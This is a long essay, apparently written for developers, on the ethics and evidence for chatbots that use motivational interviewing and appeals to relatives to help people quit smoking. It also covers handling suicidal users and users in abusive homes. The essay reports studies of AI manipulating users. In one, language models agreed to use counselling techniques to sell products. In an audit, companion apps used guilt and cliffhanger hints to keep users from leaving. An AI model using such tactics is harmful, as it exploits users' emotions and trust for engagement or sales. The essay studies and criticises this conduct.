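In his 1994 paper, Miller separates three things people may mean when they call the method manipulative: it changes behaviour, it does so in people who haven't asked to change, and it may work through processes that aren't immediately apparent. The first is true of any good advice. The second applies to the man with the cough, who didn't ask about smoking. A single question he can ignore is only a small intrusion, but a full counselling session disguised as small talk would be a large one. The third is the most serious, especially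 for anyone who thinks manipulation is hidden influence. The man can read every word the assistant writes and still not realise that it follows up his reasons for quitting more than his reasons for smoking.

The founders' main defence is that the method can't create a motive, because a counsellor has nothing to draw out of someone who has no reason of his own to change. Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, suspect instead that encouraging any remark in favour of a change can affect behaviour, whether or not the remark expresses something the person cares about. Suppose the smoker mentions in passing that cigarettes are expensive, and the assistant returns to money three times. He may agree to quit this week even though he never cared much about the money. The method often fails, as one would expect if it needed a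 real motive, but Black and Helgason point out that its failure to manipulate some people doesn't show that it manipulates nobody.

Some trials suggest the steering is part of what makes the method work. In one trial described in Miller's 2023 review, empathic listening did better than a control condition only when combined with the selective techniques. In another, people who got the full method changed sooner, but those who got only the listening had caught up by the end of treatment. Miller also reports that going evenly through the pros and cons with ambivalent people tends to weaken their commitment to change. So an operator can't assume a neutral version would help as many smokers quit.

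Neutrality is still right for some decisions. Miller and Rollnick consider it entirely appropriate to discuss pros and cons evenly when the counsellor wants to avoid influencing the choice. Black and Helgason discuss whether counsellors should encourage dying patients to tell their families. They think a neutral approach is preferable in principle, because a patient who is estranged from his family may have good reasons not to tell them, but they warn that this approach takes more skill. An assistant should likewise stay neutral when a user is deciding whether to have an optional knee operation. Smoking is different, because quitting would benefit nearly every smoker's health, and many smokers already say they want to quit.

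When the counsellor does favour an outcome, Black and Helgason want him to be open about his aims and methods and to get the person's consent. An assistant could say, "I think quitting would help you, so I'll mostly ask about your reasons for doing it. Is that all right?" This resolves most of the worry about hidden processes, because the man knows that the assistant favours quitting, and he can see and correct each reflection. On those terms, selective reflection seems a fair way to talk to an adult about smoking, and much fairer than predicting how his daughter will feel.

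### When the operator has a stake

The method's founders are much stricter about counsellors who stand to gain. Miller and Rollnick, in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI*, describe a diamond company's job advertisement for a motivational interviewer to help it sell more diamonds. They reply that nobody should ever use the method to sell products or to get people to do something that benefits the provider. Their 2009 article also rules out using it to fill beds in a private clinic or to recruit research participants. They later added compassion to their account of the method, defined as a commitment to the client's best interests, because they had seen that some of its techniques could serve the counsellor instead.

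Taken literally, a ban on anything that benefits the provider would exclude a stop-smoking clinic that gets paid for each person who quits. The 2009 article sets a more workable standard: the change should be in the person's own interest, not another person's or organisation's. An insurer's assistant that helps the man quit may save the insurer money, but quitting is good for him whoever else gains. That defence fails if the assistant draws out his reasons for choosing the insurer's cheapest treatment. It also fails for a gum maker's assistant that warmly reflects "I might try the gum" but ignores "my brother used patches".

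This favouritism is hard to spot because each reply looks like good listening. The man would have to compare many conversations to see that the assistant follows up only on gum. When the operator profits from one option, the assistant should use the method only to discuss whether to quit, and plainly describe each treatment's advantages and drawbacks.

Compassion is also a weak safeguard for software. Black and Forsberg object that even a well-meaning counsellor can be wrong about what is good for a client, as when a cancer specialist sincerely but mistakenly favours another round of chemotherapy. They conclude that individual counsellors or institutions shouldn't be left to decide when to use motivational interviewing. An assistant has no clear motives to rely on, so the case for a check by someone other than its operator is even stronger. In *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*,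 a reply to critics, Miller (1995) agrees at least that the method is hard to judge apart from its goals and setting.

Kong and Moon (2025), in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, asked five models to use motivational interviewing to sell things. All five complied for diamonds, phones, books and other harmless goods, mostly without warning. They usually refused for alcohol, cigarettes and vapes, although two small Llama models complied fairly often. The best model scored 95% on a test of knowledge about the method, so ignorance doesn't explain its answers. Asking the models to first consider the method's purpose and ethical use improved their answers. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But nicotine gum is more like phones than cigarettes, so an operator shouldn't count on the model to object.

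### What trials with human counsellors show

Motivational interviewing has been studied far more than guilt appeals on health topics. Miller counted more than 1,900 controlled trials by 2022, and between two-thirds and three-quarters of them reported significant benefits. The average effects were small to medium, which by the usual convention means a g of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Results varied a lot between studies, between clinics in the same study and between counsellors in the same clinic. For smoking, the first trials showed little promise, but Miller thinks later ones justify using the method as one part of treatment. He founded the method and earns royalties from it, so his reading is probably on the optimistic side.

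It is often unclear what these trials tested. In *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller (2025) concede that most researchers never measured how well the counsellors used the method. In one meta-analysis of trials in health care, the studies that did measure it found smaller effects, perhaps because careful studies produce less flattering results. Another meta-analysis found smaller effects when counsellors followed a manual, and Forsberg and colleagues suggest that manuals and rating scales may miss something that good counsellors do. Either explanation is bad news for chatbots, whose instructions are a sort of manual and which developers usually judge with the same rating scales.

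Most trials also combined the method with other treatment. Miller reports that adding it to an effective treatment often improves the results or makes them last longer, which is another reason to offer the smoker nicotine replacement as well.

### MIBot

Ali and colleagues describe MIBot, a chatbot for smokers. Engineers and clinicians in Toronto built it by writing one long set of instructions for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They tested each draft on simulated smokers and on colleagues playing smokers, and experts in motivational interviewing read the transcripts. With early drafts, MIBot talked too much, made assumptions about how heavily the person smoked, brought up smoking too quickly and started planning too soon. A second copy of the model checked every reply for anything harmful, such as a suggestion to smoke, and had MIBot rewrite the reply if necessary.

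The researchers then paid 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day to talk to MIBot once, typically for about 19 minutes. They had selected these people from a group of 159, mainly because they had little confidence that they could quit. Participants rated themselves from 0 to 10 before the conversation, just after it and a week later:

| Self-rating (0 to 10) | Before | Just after | A week later |
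|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The rise in smokers' confidence that they could quit was the main result, because confidence predicts later success fairly well. After a week, about 60% of participants were more confident, 28% hadn't changed, and the rest were less confident. Average readiness to quit also rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant.

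Even the gain in confidence is hard to credit to MIBot, because the study had no control group. People selected for unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time anyway, and paid participants may give the answers they think the researchers want. Reading a leaflet for twenty minutes might also have raised their confidence. Ali and colleagues mention a study of human counselling in which confidence rose by 2.5 points, but that took five sessions over ten weeks.

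MIBot followed motivational interviewing closely. By the researchers' automated count, 98% of its remarks were consistent with the method, compared with 92% in a collection of good human demonstrations and 48% in a collection of poor ones. Of the participants' remarks for or against changing, 59% were in favour, compared with 53% in the good demonstrations. GPT-4o both generated the counselling and classified the remarks, although its labels agreed substantially with those of four human raters on ten transcripts. The researchers also counted every question as consistent, including closed ones.

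A high score of this kind doesn't rule out a harmful reply. For example, "So smoking is taking you away from Ana" could easily pass as a reflection. Participants gave MIBot 42 out of 50 for empathy, while nurses in another study averaged 46. They rated MIBot poorly on showing interest in them as a whole person. Memory might help with that, if the user has agreed to it.

### Simulated smokers

Testing a chatbot on real smokers is slow and may expose them to a bad counsellor, so developers often use a language model to play the client. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, show how misleading these simulated clients can be. They turned the MIBot transcripts into 83 profiles, each with a smoker's background, reasons for quitting, reasons against and possible next steps. They then compared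 the usual kind of simulation, which gives the model the whole profile at the start, with their own version, Evoke-Sim, which releases it bit by bit.

An Evoke-Sim client goes through three stages. The counsellor first has to draw out at least one reason for quitting and one against, then elicit clearly more change talk than sustain talk, and only then discuss next steps. A client reveals at most one new item per turn, and only if the counsellor asks about it. If the counsellor keeps pressing for a commitment too early, the client ends the conversation.

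Zhu and colleagues tried three counsellors on both kinds of client: a deliberately pushy and confrontational one, MIBot's instructions, and a new counsellor called MI-Evoke. The same model, GPT-5.2, played every part. Success meant that the client committed to a next step:

| Counsellor | Usual simulated clients | Evoke-Sim clients |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% |
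| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% |

Ordinary simulated users are so agreeable that a counsellor who argues with them succeeds nine times out of ten, as the first column shows. This should worry any operator that tests its assistant on them, because a message like reply F might do equally well.

The figures in the second column also need careful interpretation. Evoke-Sim's rules make the client refuse or defend smoking whenever the counsellor departs from the method, so the confrontational counsellor could hardly have succeeded. Its 0% shows that the rules work, but doesn't show that real smokers resist confrontation. MI-Evoke had an unfair advantage because it could read the simulation's signals about the client's state, which no real smoker supplies. The simulated clients also invented facts in 47% of their turns, compared with 7% for the real people who had talked to MIBot.

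MIBot's result is the most useful of the three. MIBot got Evoke-Sim clients to reveal 90% of their reasons against quitting but only 32% of their reasons for it, so a patient, sympathetic chatbot may just collect obstacles to quitting. Rewarding the chatbot for producing more change talk could backfire, because a smoker can say "I really should quit" just to end the conversation. *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing*, a commentary on the psychology of motivation, also warns that pressing people for more change talk is likely to be less effective and to reduce their sense of choosing for themselves.

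Controlled studies with real people are scarcer. *New Doc on the Block*, a review of AI systems that deliver the method, found 15 studies, three of them randomised. One compared a motivational chatbot for smokers with a neutral one, and the other two used a confrontational chatbot as the comparison. Most of the rest were pilots or early tests. For example, Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, recruited 23 smokers to test whether such a tool was practical and acceptable. Ali and colleagues planned a randomised trial of MIBot against a simpler digital programme, which is the right sort of comparison, particularly if the trial follows people long enough to see who has stopped smoking.

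### When to ask and when to answer

Asking works best when the user knows the facts and is torn about what to do. The man with the cough has probably known for thirty years that smoking is bad for him, so B is more likely than A to get him to say something new. B also means the assistant doesn't have to guess whether Ana, money or his own lungs matter most to him.

Someone who has already decided needs practical help. If he writes, "I'm stopping on Monday, what should I buy?", the assistant should tell him about nicotine replacement and not ask why he wants to stop. Miller reports that the method can delay or reduce progress in people who are ready or confident, probably because the counsellor keeps going over their reasons when they want a plan.

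The assistant should also speak plainly when the user may not know something important. If he smokes indoors, it should tell him that smoke at home harms children, whether or not he would have thought of it himself. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of motivational interviewing in veterinary practice, lists a similar ethical problem in cases where the animal's interests differ from the owner's. And if the user is coughing up blood, the assistant should tell him to get medical help promptly and leave the discussion of smoking for later.

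The Buffalo guide advises counsellors to ask permission before giving information, but a user who asks a direct question has already given permission. If someone asks whether he can wear a nicotine patch in the shower, the assistant should answer rather than ask how he feels about patches. MIBot's participants were paid to spend twenty minutes talking about smoking, but most people who ask an assistant about a cough have not set aside that much time.

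A sensible default is for the assistant to answer the question first and then, if smoking is relevant, ask B once. If he responds with a reason, the assistant can reflect it back and let him decide what to say next. If he replies, "No idea, do I need an X-ray?", the assistant should answer his question about the X-ray.

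## Sending such appeals through a health app

Reply C, "You said you want to keep up with Ana at football. Does that still matter here?", is easy to ignore once. If an app sends it every evening, the smoker will have had the same question about his daughter thirty times by the end of the month. By then it is nagging, though the wording is still polite, and it may also have stopped working. Researchers don't seem to have measured this for messages about relatives, but they have found that prompts to go for a walk lose their effect within a few weeks.

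### Measuring one prompt at a time

An ordinary randomised trial that gives some people an app and others nothing can show whether the app helps, but not whether a particular message did. A micro-randomised trial repeatedly and randomly assigns each person to receive a prompt or not. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using HeartSteps, an app that encouraged inactive adults to walk more.

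HeartSteps had five "decision points" a day, at times each participant had chosen, such as lunchtime or after dinner. At each one, the software randomly chose whether to suggest a short walk (30% chance), suggest a minute or two of movement to break up sitting (30%), or send nothing (40%). A wristband then counted the person's steps for half an hour. The effect of a suggestion is the average count after a suggestion minus the average count after none. Because the choice was random, sunny days and good moods should be about equally common in both sets of moments. Researchers can make the same comparison early and late in the trial to see whether the effect shrinks.

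Micro-randomized trials collect a lot of data from a few people. HeartSteps ran for six weeks with 44 adults, and *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports 7,770 possible decision points for 37 of them.

On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the 253 that people took without one, a 14% gain that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). At the start of the trial, the gain was 167 steps, or 66%. Suggestions to walk added 271 steps at the start and averaged 59 over the six weeks. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

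Qian and colleagues warn that people get used to repeated notifications (habituation) and may eventually stop noticing them. If the notification suggests a walk, this mostly wastes a message. A reminder about Ana could do more damage, because by the sixth week it might hardly help the smoker while still applying most of the pressure and causing more irritation.

An operator could test reply C in the same way, with users who have agreed to it. Each evening the app would randomly send C, a plain message about quitting, or nothing. The operator would then compare how much people smoked before bed. Comparing C with the plain message would show whether mentioning Ana has any additional effect.

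This design is less suited to finding the best number of reminders a week. If Monday's message annoys the smoker, he may still be annoyed on Tuesday, when the app sends nothing. To compare whole strategies, Qian and colleagues recommend randomising each person once, at the start. Their example is a 120-day trial of BariFit, a programme for people who had had weight-loss surgery, which gave some participants a step goal every day and others about one day off a week. An operator could likewise assign some users a weekly reminder about their families and others a monthly one, and compare how many in each group quit.

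### Trials of AI-written coaching

Prompting people to be active has had mixed results. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a review of apps that adapt their prompts to the user's situation, found four micro-randomised trials in which people took more steps soon after a prompt and three in which they didn't.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial, which enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users, of whom 7,711 had enough data to analyse. One group got no messages. The others got one a day for 60 days, chosen at random, based on a survey they had filled in at the start, or by an algorithm that learned from everyone's step counts. Behavioural scientists wrote most of the roughly 155 messages and checked the ones that language models had written.

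In the first month, people whose messages the algorithm chose walked 296 more steps a day than people who got no messages, after adjusting for each group's starting level. In the second month, the gap was 210 steps. Messages chosen at random or by the survey made no significant difference. The four comparisons specified in advance all concerned the second month, and none was significant. The 210-step gap was significant but wasn't one of the four. Daily messages seem to do very little unless they are chosen well.

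In this trial, messages about people's physical surroundings got the worst ratings, apparently because they were often written as if users had pavements or stairs nearby. A wrong guess about a daughter could hurt a user far more than a wrong guess about a staircase. The algorithm's target was the number of steps in the 24 hours after each message. Lee and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the fading effect, since the target did not include later activity. If an operator let a similar algorithm choose messages about relatives, the algorithm would favour whatever worked by the next day, which could well be reply E, "Ana will blame herself if you get ill".

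Smaller studies have mostly measured whether people like AI-written messages. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sent 54 people a daily message for four weeks. Each day's message was randomly chosen to be either a fixed template or one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the person's answers to a short survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the AI-written messages about 3.8 and the templates about 2.7. The templates were also shorter, which may explain some of the gap. Letting the model see the previous ten days of a person's answers and messages made no clear difference (3.9 compared with 3.8), so a longer memory may add less than developers hope. Messages about the downsides of inactivity got the lowest ratings, and messages about the benefits of exercise got the highest.

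In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 68% of 632 participants preferred an AI-written coaching text to one by a human expert. Neither study shows that the preferred messages got anyone to move more.

None of these trials was designed to compare a reminder about the user's family with a message that left the family out. The closest is probably *A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial*, which sent parents of young children seven texts a day for two weeks and measured how active both parent and child were afterwards. But the children were participants, which is different from using a child as a reason for a parent to change. A developer who wants to send reply C as a notification has no direct evidence on whether it works, how fast its effect fades or whom it upsets.

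### Timing, frequency and the lock screen

The developer still has to choose when to send the message. For anything about the smoker's family, a calm time that he has picked himself is a better default than the moment of craving. He decides whether to light up during a craving, but that is also when he is least able to think about the message and most likely to feel accused by a reminder of his daughter. The app would also have to guess when he has a craving from his location or habits, and he may not like being watched that closely. During a craving, the app can suggest a lozenge or a distraction instead. It can remind him of Ana then if he has left a standing instruction to do so when he wants a cigarette.

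No trial has shown how many family reminders a week are too many. Qian and colleagues advise developers to send the minimum that achieves the effect and to treat "do nothing" as an option at every decision point. A limit of one a week would be a cautious start, but that number is a judgement, and the developer should test it against fewer. The limit should cover all messages about the same family member, however they are worded, so five differently phrased messages about Ana would count as five.

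It is harder to know when to stop if he doesn't respond. The HeartSteps team planned to send two suggestions a day, but found in pilot tests that people missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket. They decided to send three so that people would see two. That is reasonable for a suggestion to stretch your legs, but sending extra family reminders would be a mistake, since on some days he will see them all.

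The same figures help interpret unanswered reminders. If a user misses one notification in three, the chance that he misses two in a row is about one in nine, so after two unanswered reminders he has very probably seen at least one. (This assumes that each miss is independent, which fails if he has left his phone at home for a week.) The app should then stop sending reminders. When he next opens it, it can tell him that they are off and that he can turn them back on. If the app stops too early, he loses a message of unproven value, but if it continues, a man who is deliberately ignoring messages about his daughter has to keep ignoring them. HeartSteps also let people mute suggestions for up to eight hours. An app that sends family reminders should also let people mute them permanently.

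Relatives' names should not appear on a lock screen. *MRT-SS Calculator* (2016), which describes a tool for planning trials of apps like HeartSteps, reports that HeartSteps displayed its suggestions there with a sound, a vibration or a light. "Nice weather for a walk" reveals nothing private to a stranger who sees it, but "You said you want to keep up with Ana" tells a colleague about the smoker's child and possibly about his health. Ana, who is eight, may also see it if she picks up his phone. His agreement to hear about her in a private chat doesn't extend to showing the message to other people. The notification can say only that he has a message, without mentioning smoking.

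### Guilt and false records

Many health apps depend on what users report, and guilt gives people a reason to leave things out. Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an app that has told her several times how much her grandson needs her to stay well. After his birthday party, her blood glucose is high. If she enters the real number, she may hear about her grandson again, so she may enter a lower one or skip the entry. If she hides her high readings, the app may tell her that her current treatment is working, and her doctor may think so too.

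There is little evidence that guilt leads users to misreport their health data. In *To Deceive or Self-Deceive?*, a bachelor's thesis on diabetes chatbots, Mădăras (2025) cites research in which users reported their glucose inaccurately, and suggests that some may do so to protect themselves from guilt or distress. She found no studies linking deception to how people manage diabetes, so she combined research on why people deceive with separate research on why people struggle to manage the disease. Low self-esteem, poor self-control and negative emotions appeared in both, which makes guilt a plausible cause of misreporting.

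Mădăras proposes that instead of saying "You missed your medication again", a chatbot might tell the user that she is making progress and that taking her medication more consistently could help her feel even better. This removes the scolding, but it may be untrue, because someone who has missed four days out of seven may not be making progress. "There's no dose recorded for yesterday. Did you take one?" avoids both problems. It also allows for her having taken the tablet and forgotten to record it.

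False records would also make guilt appeals look better than they are. Suppose an operator tests reply E and finds that the men who got it reported smoking three fewer cigarettes a day. They may have smoked less, or they may have been too ashamed to give the real number, and the operator can't tell which from their reports alone. Any system that learns from self-reports could therefore end up sending more of the messages that make people lie. HeartSteps avoided this problem by counting steps with a wristband, and the trial with expectant fathers in China confirmed quitting with a breath test. An operator that tests any appeal to guilt needs an objective measurement like these, at least for a sample of users.

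There are other ways to get people to keep reporting. Qian and colleagues describe SARA, an app that asked young people who drank heavily or used cannabis to fill in a survey every evening. Its developers tested sending an encouraging song lyric or celebrity quotation two hours before the survey and a meme or animated picture as a reward afterwards. Neither gives users a reason to hide how much they drank.

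### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

So far the operator has wanted the user to get healthier. But many apps also make money from the time people spend in them, and research on AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or support, shows how emotional appeals can be used to keep users in an app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, each time exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying it was leaving.

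In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the companion would suffer if abandoned. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none of these tactics. Including it lowers the overall figure to 31% of 1,200 goodbyes. The audit doesn't show that anyone planned these replies. They could come from a company's instructions, from training, or from the characters that the apps' users create.

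De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a companion app for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the third, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

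| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds in the chat | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
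| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

(The neutral farewell was warmer in the first experiment than in the last.)

Every tactic kept people in the chat longer. Those who got the hint stayed out of curiosity, and with the other tactics, anger accounted for some of the extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite, as if the chatbot's feelings could be hurt. In the remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

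Guilt did not explain any of the extra time. This does not show that guilt appeals in health apps are harmless, because these people had known the chatbot for only fifteen minutes and had little reason to feel they owed it anything. The smoker has known Ana for eight years, and an appeal that uses a real daughter draws on a tie that no chatbot had in this experiment.

The finding about the hint applies more directly. The hint held people longest, and although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, they were no more inclined to leave the app. An operator that watches only for complaints and cancellations would conclude that nothing was wrong. The health version might be "Before you go, there's something about Ana you should think about", which would probably keep many fathers reading.

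A health app's aim doesn't justify using these appeals to keep a user in the chat, because another minute there won't improve his health. The app should sometimes speak up when a user is leaving, for instance if he mentions coughing up blood and then says goodnight. It can do so in one sentence that gives the whole reason, without holding anything back to make him stay.

### Who benefits from the reminder

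The ethicist Marijn Sax argues that for-profit health apps can turn people's wish to be healthy into a means of making money. Because the wish is real, an app that uses it for sales can look much like one that is trying to help. The message "Ana needs you healthy" may come from a stop-smoking programme or from a company that wants the user to subscribe before a free trial ends.

When an app charges a subscription for help with quitting, its operator earns more from a user who keeps trying than from one who succeeds and no longer needs the app. This can affect the app's messages even if the operator isn't cynical. If its staff test many versions of the cancellation page and keep the one that loses the fewest subscribers, they may well end up with an appeal to guilt such as "Are you giving up on Ana?"

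Flourish is a mild counterexample. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. One app can't show that this is why it let users leave normally, but it does show that a companion app can. Google sells Fitbit devices and its staff ran the Fitbit trial, but the algorithm's target was steps, not minutes in the app. A commercial operator can therefore choose a target that matches the user's interest, even if 24 hours was too short.

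Where the law lets insurers charge smokers more, an insurer that would save money if the smoker quit may also gain from learning that he smokes. A message like "Be honest about today's cigarettes, for Ana" would help the insurer learn this while seeming meant to help him quit. An employer that offers a wellness app may want fewer sick days, which is usually good for the employee too. But the employee depends on the employer for his income, and he may suspect that his manager can see whether he opened the message. This makes even reply C hard to ignore. An insurer or employer should leave family reminders off unless the user turns them on, and should not be able to see whether he has.

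Banning appeals to family, guilt or identity from any message about staying in the chat, renewing, upgrading or sharing more data would remove most of the commercial temptation, whoever the operator is. A developer can apply this rule by asking which figure a message is supposed to improve. An appeal may be worth testing if the aim is to increase the number of people who have stopped smoking, but it does not belong in a message meant to increase the number who open the app on a Sunday.

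## When a relationship should not be brought up

A single mention of a relative can harm some users, even if the operator earns nothing from it and the user once agreed to it. A man who is thinking of suicide may take it as proof that he hurts everyone around him. A woman whose husband reads her messages may get into trouble because of it. The assistant usually can't confirm that a user is in such a situation, but it can respond to the signs and leave relatives out until the user mentions them.

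### Suicidal thoughts

The temptation to mention family is strongest when someone talks about suicide, because family ties seem to keep people alive. In *Reasons for staying alive when you are thinking of killing yourself*, Linehan, Goodstein and colleagues (1983) collected 72 such reasons from 65 adults and reduced them to 48 for a questionnaire, the Reasons for Living Inventory, in which people rate how important each reason is to them from 1 to 6. The version in the PhenX Toolkit's *Deterrents to Suicide* includes "My family depends upon me and needs me" and "I would not want my family to feel guilty afterwards". The second says much the same thing in the first person as reply E, "Ana will blame herself if you get ill".

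Besch, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to Live During a Suicidal Crisis*, gave the questionnaire to 61 people in a Geneva hospital's crisis unit. Responsibility to family scored highest, with an average of 4.3, followed by concerns about children (3.9) and the belief that one can cope and that things will improve (3.4). In earlier studies, mostly of people at lower risk, the belief in coping scored highest. Family reasons may therefore weaken less in a crisis than the belief in coping, but they may not be enough by themselves. Seven of the 16 patients who scored low on everything except responsibility to family had attempted suicide before, compared with one of the ten who scored high on everything, though with groups this small the difference could be chance.

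The wider evidence is also only suggestive. *Do reasons for living protect against suicidal thoughts and behaviors?* (2016), a review of 39 studies, concluded that reasons for living may protect people from suicidal thoughts and behaviors. However, it put most weight on moral objections to suicide and people's belief that they can cope, and it found no studies of deaths by suicide. Fear of disapproval seems to matter less than responsibility for others. In *Development and validation of the SuPr-10 questionnaire for suicidality assessment*, 59% of participants named responsibility for others as a reason for not attempting suicide, and only 15% named fear of disapproval.

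An assistant shouldn't necessarily supply these reasons itself. Suppose the man with the cough writes one night that he has let everyone down and might kill himself. He may have thought about Ana all evening and concluded that she would be better off without him. *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviours* (2021), Mental Health First Aid International's guidelines for the public, includes this belief in its account of why people attempt suicide. *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk*, a survey, measured both the feeling of being a burden and the feeling of not belonging, and found that only the feeling of being a burden was independently linked with suicide risk. If the assistant replies "Think what this would do to Ana", a man who feels like a burden may hear one more way in which he hurts his daughter. The reply also invites him to argue that she doesn't need him.

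The first-aid guidelines rule out using guilt or threats, such as telling someone that his suicide would ruin other people's lives. Helpers also shouldn't debate whether suicide is right or wrong, or offer glib reassurance like "you have everything going for you". They should ask the person directly whether he is thinking of suicide, which does not put the idea in his head, and let him talk about why he wants to die.

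This advice comes from expert opinion, because a trial in which relatives tried guilt on suicidal people would be unethical. For *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014) asked 41 professionals and 35 people who had been suicidal to rate 436 pieces of advice. The guidelines kept the 164 that at least 80% of each panel considered important. The two panels mostly agreed, but 76% of those who had been suicidal supported reminding a suicidal person that they are loved and would be missed, compared with 33% of the professionals. The guidelines therefore left that advice out.

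"You would be missed" is much gentler than an accusation, and it might be the right thing for the man's sister to say, because she would be telling him about her own feelings. But an assistant can't miss him and doesn't know who would.

### Asking for a reason instead of supplying one

When clinicians bring up reasons for living, they ask the patient to name them. They commonly use a safety plan, a short list of what the person will do in a crisis. The Stanley and Brown (2008) form in *Safety Plan Template* has spaces for people the patient can ask for help, professionals to call, and, at the bottom, the one thing that is most important to the patient and worth living for. The patient decides whether a relative appears on the form as someone to call, as a reason to live, or not at all. In *Relapse Prevention Intervention after Suicidal Event (RISE)*, a short therapy programme for people in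 hospital after a recent suicide attempt, patients prepare a "Hope Box" between sessions, with photos, postcards or other reminders of their own reasons for living.

There is some evidence that safety plans help. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes a study of 1,640 emergency patients at American veterans' hospitals. Those who made a plan and got follow-up calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour over six months than those who had usual care. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, the calls may account for much of the difference, and the blank for a reason to live is only one line of the plan.

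The assistant can do something similar by asking, "What has kept you going until now?" Speaking of Suicide (2013), a website by the therapist Stacey Freedenthal, lists the answers her clients often give. The first is not wanting to hurt family and friends, and others include worry about what would happen to a pet and fear of death. So the person often gives the same reason the accusation would have relied on, but without having to defend himself.

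If the man answers "Ana", the assistant might say, "She matters a lot to you, even tonight," and ask whether someone could come and be with him. It shouldn't add, "Then how could you leave her?" If he answers "nothing", it shouldn't bring up football from a stored note. It can turn to his immediate safety and ask whether he is alone, whether he has a plan and the means to carry it out, and whom he could call.

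A safety plan he wrote earlier is an exception. If he named Ana in it, he did so for a night like this one, and the assistant can ask whether he wants to look at the plan together. It should ask first because his life may have changed since he wrote it. *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* (Jorm, Ross and Colucci, 2018) compared eight expert panels, including ones from India, Japan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. All eight wanted helpers to find out what had supported the person in the past and whether it was still available.

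### OpenAI's example

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, includes an almost identical message: "I let everyone down again. I think I might actually kill myself." In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant says it is sorry and acknowledges how painful it is to feel you have let people down. It suggests reaching out to someone the user trusts, such as a friend, a relative or a counsellor, and gives American crisis contacts, including the 988 line.

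OpenAI marks three other replies as violations. In one, the assistant says it isn't a therapist and just refers the user elsewhere, and in another it says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject. The third is upbeat and begins, "There's many great things in life to live for". It is dismissive and unrealistically reassuring, and OpenAI warns against both in the rule above the example. "You have a wonderful daughter to live for" would have the same faults, and it would add an obligation for someone who already thinks he has failed to meet his.

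The approved reply mentions family members only as people who might help, and "someone you trust" leaves the choice to the user. But the assistant doesn't ask whether he has a plan or whether anyone is with him, which the first-aid guidelines treat as urgent. It could ask in its next message, and an operator should test whether it does. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the main changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters.

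### Abusive or controlling relatives

People who abuse their partners or children often use guilt to keep them from leaving or telling anyone. A woman whose husband tells her every day that she is breaking up the family may hear the same thing in an assistant's "Your family needs you". If she is looking for a reason, she may take it as advice to stay. A controlling husband may also read her phone and find out what she has been discussing, which could put her in danger.

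A user whose husband is abusing her may not use the word "abuse". She might ask how to delete a conversation, say that she has to check with him before booking a doctor's appointment, or worry about how he will react to an ordinary expense. Any of these can have an innocent explanation, so the assistant shouldn't tell her that her husband is abusive. It can stop suggesting that she talk to him and ask instead, "Is there anyone you feel safe talking to about this?" It can also ask whether it is safe to message her on this phone. If she describes violence or threats, it should tell her about domestic violence services and, if she is in immediate danger, the emergency number.

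OpenAI requires its models to support users' ties to other people. In one example, a user wants to stop talking to friends who never understand, and the approved reply suggests that the friends may still care. That is sensible when friends are slow to understand, but it would be bad advice for a user whose husband hits her. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes guiding people to friends, family or a professional "when appropriate", and an operator should specify when it isn't.

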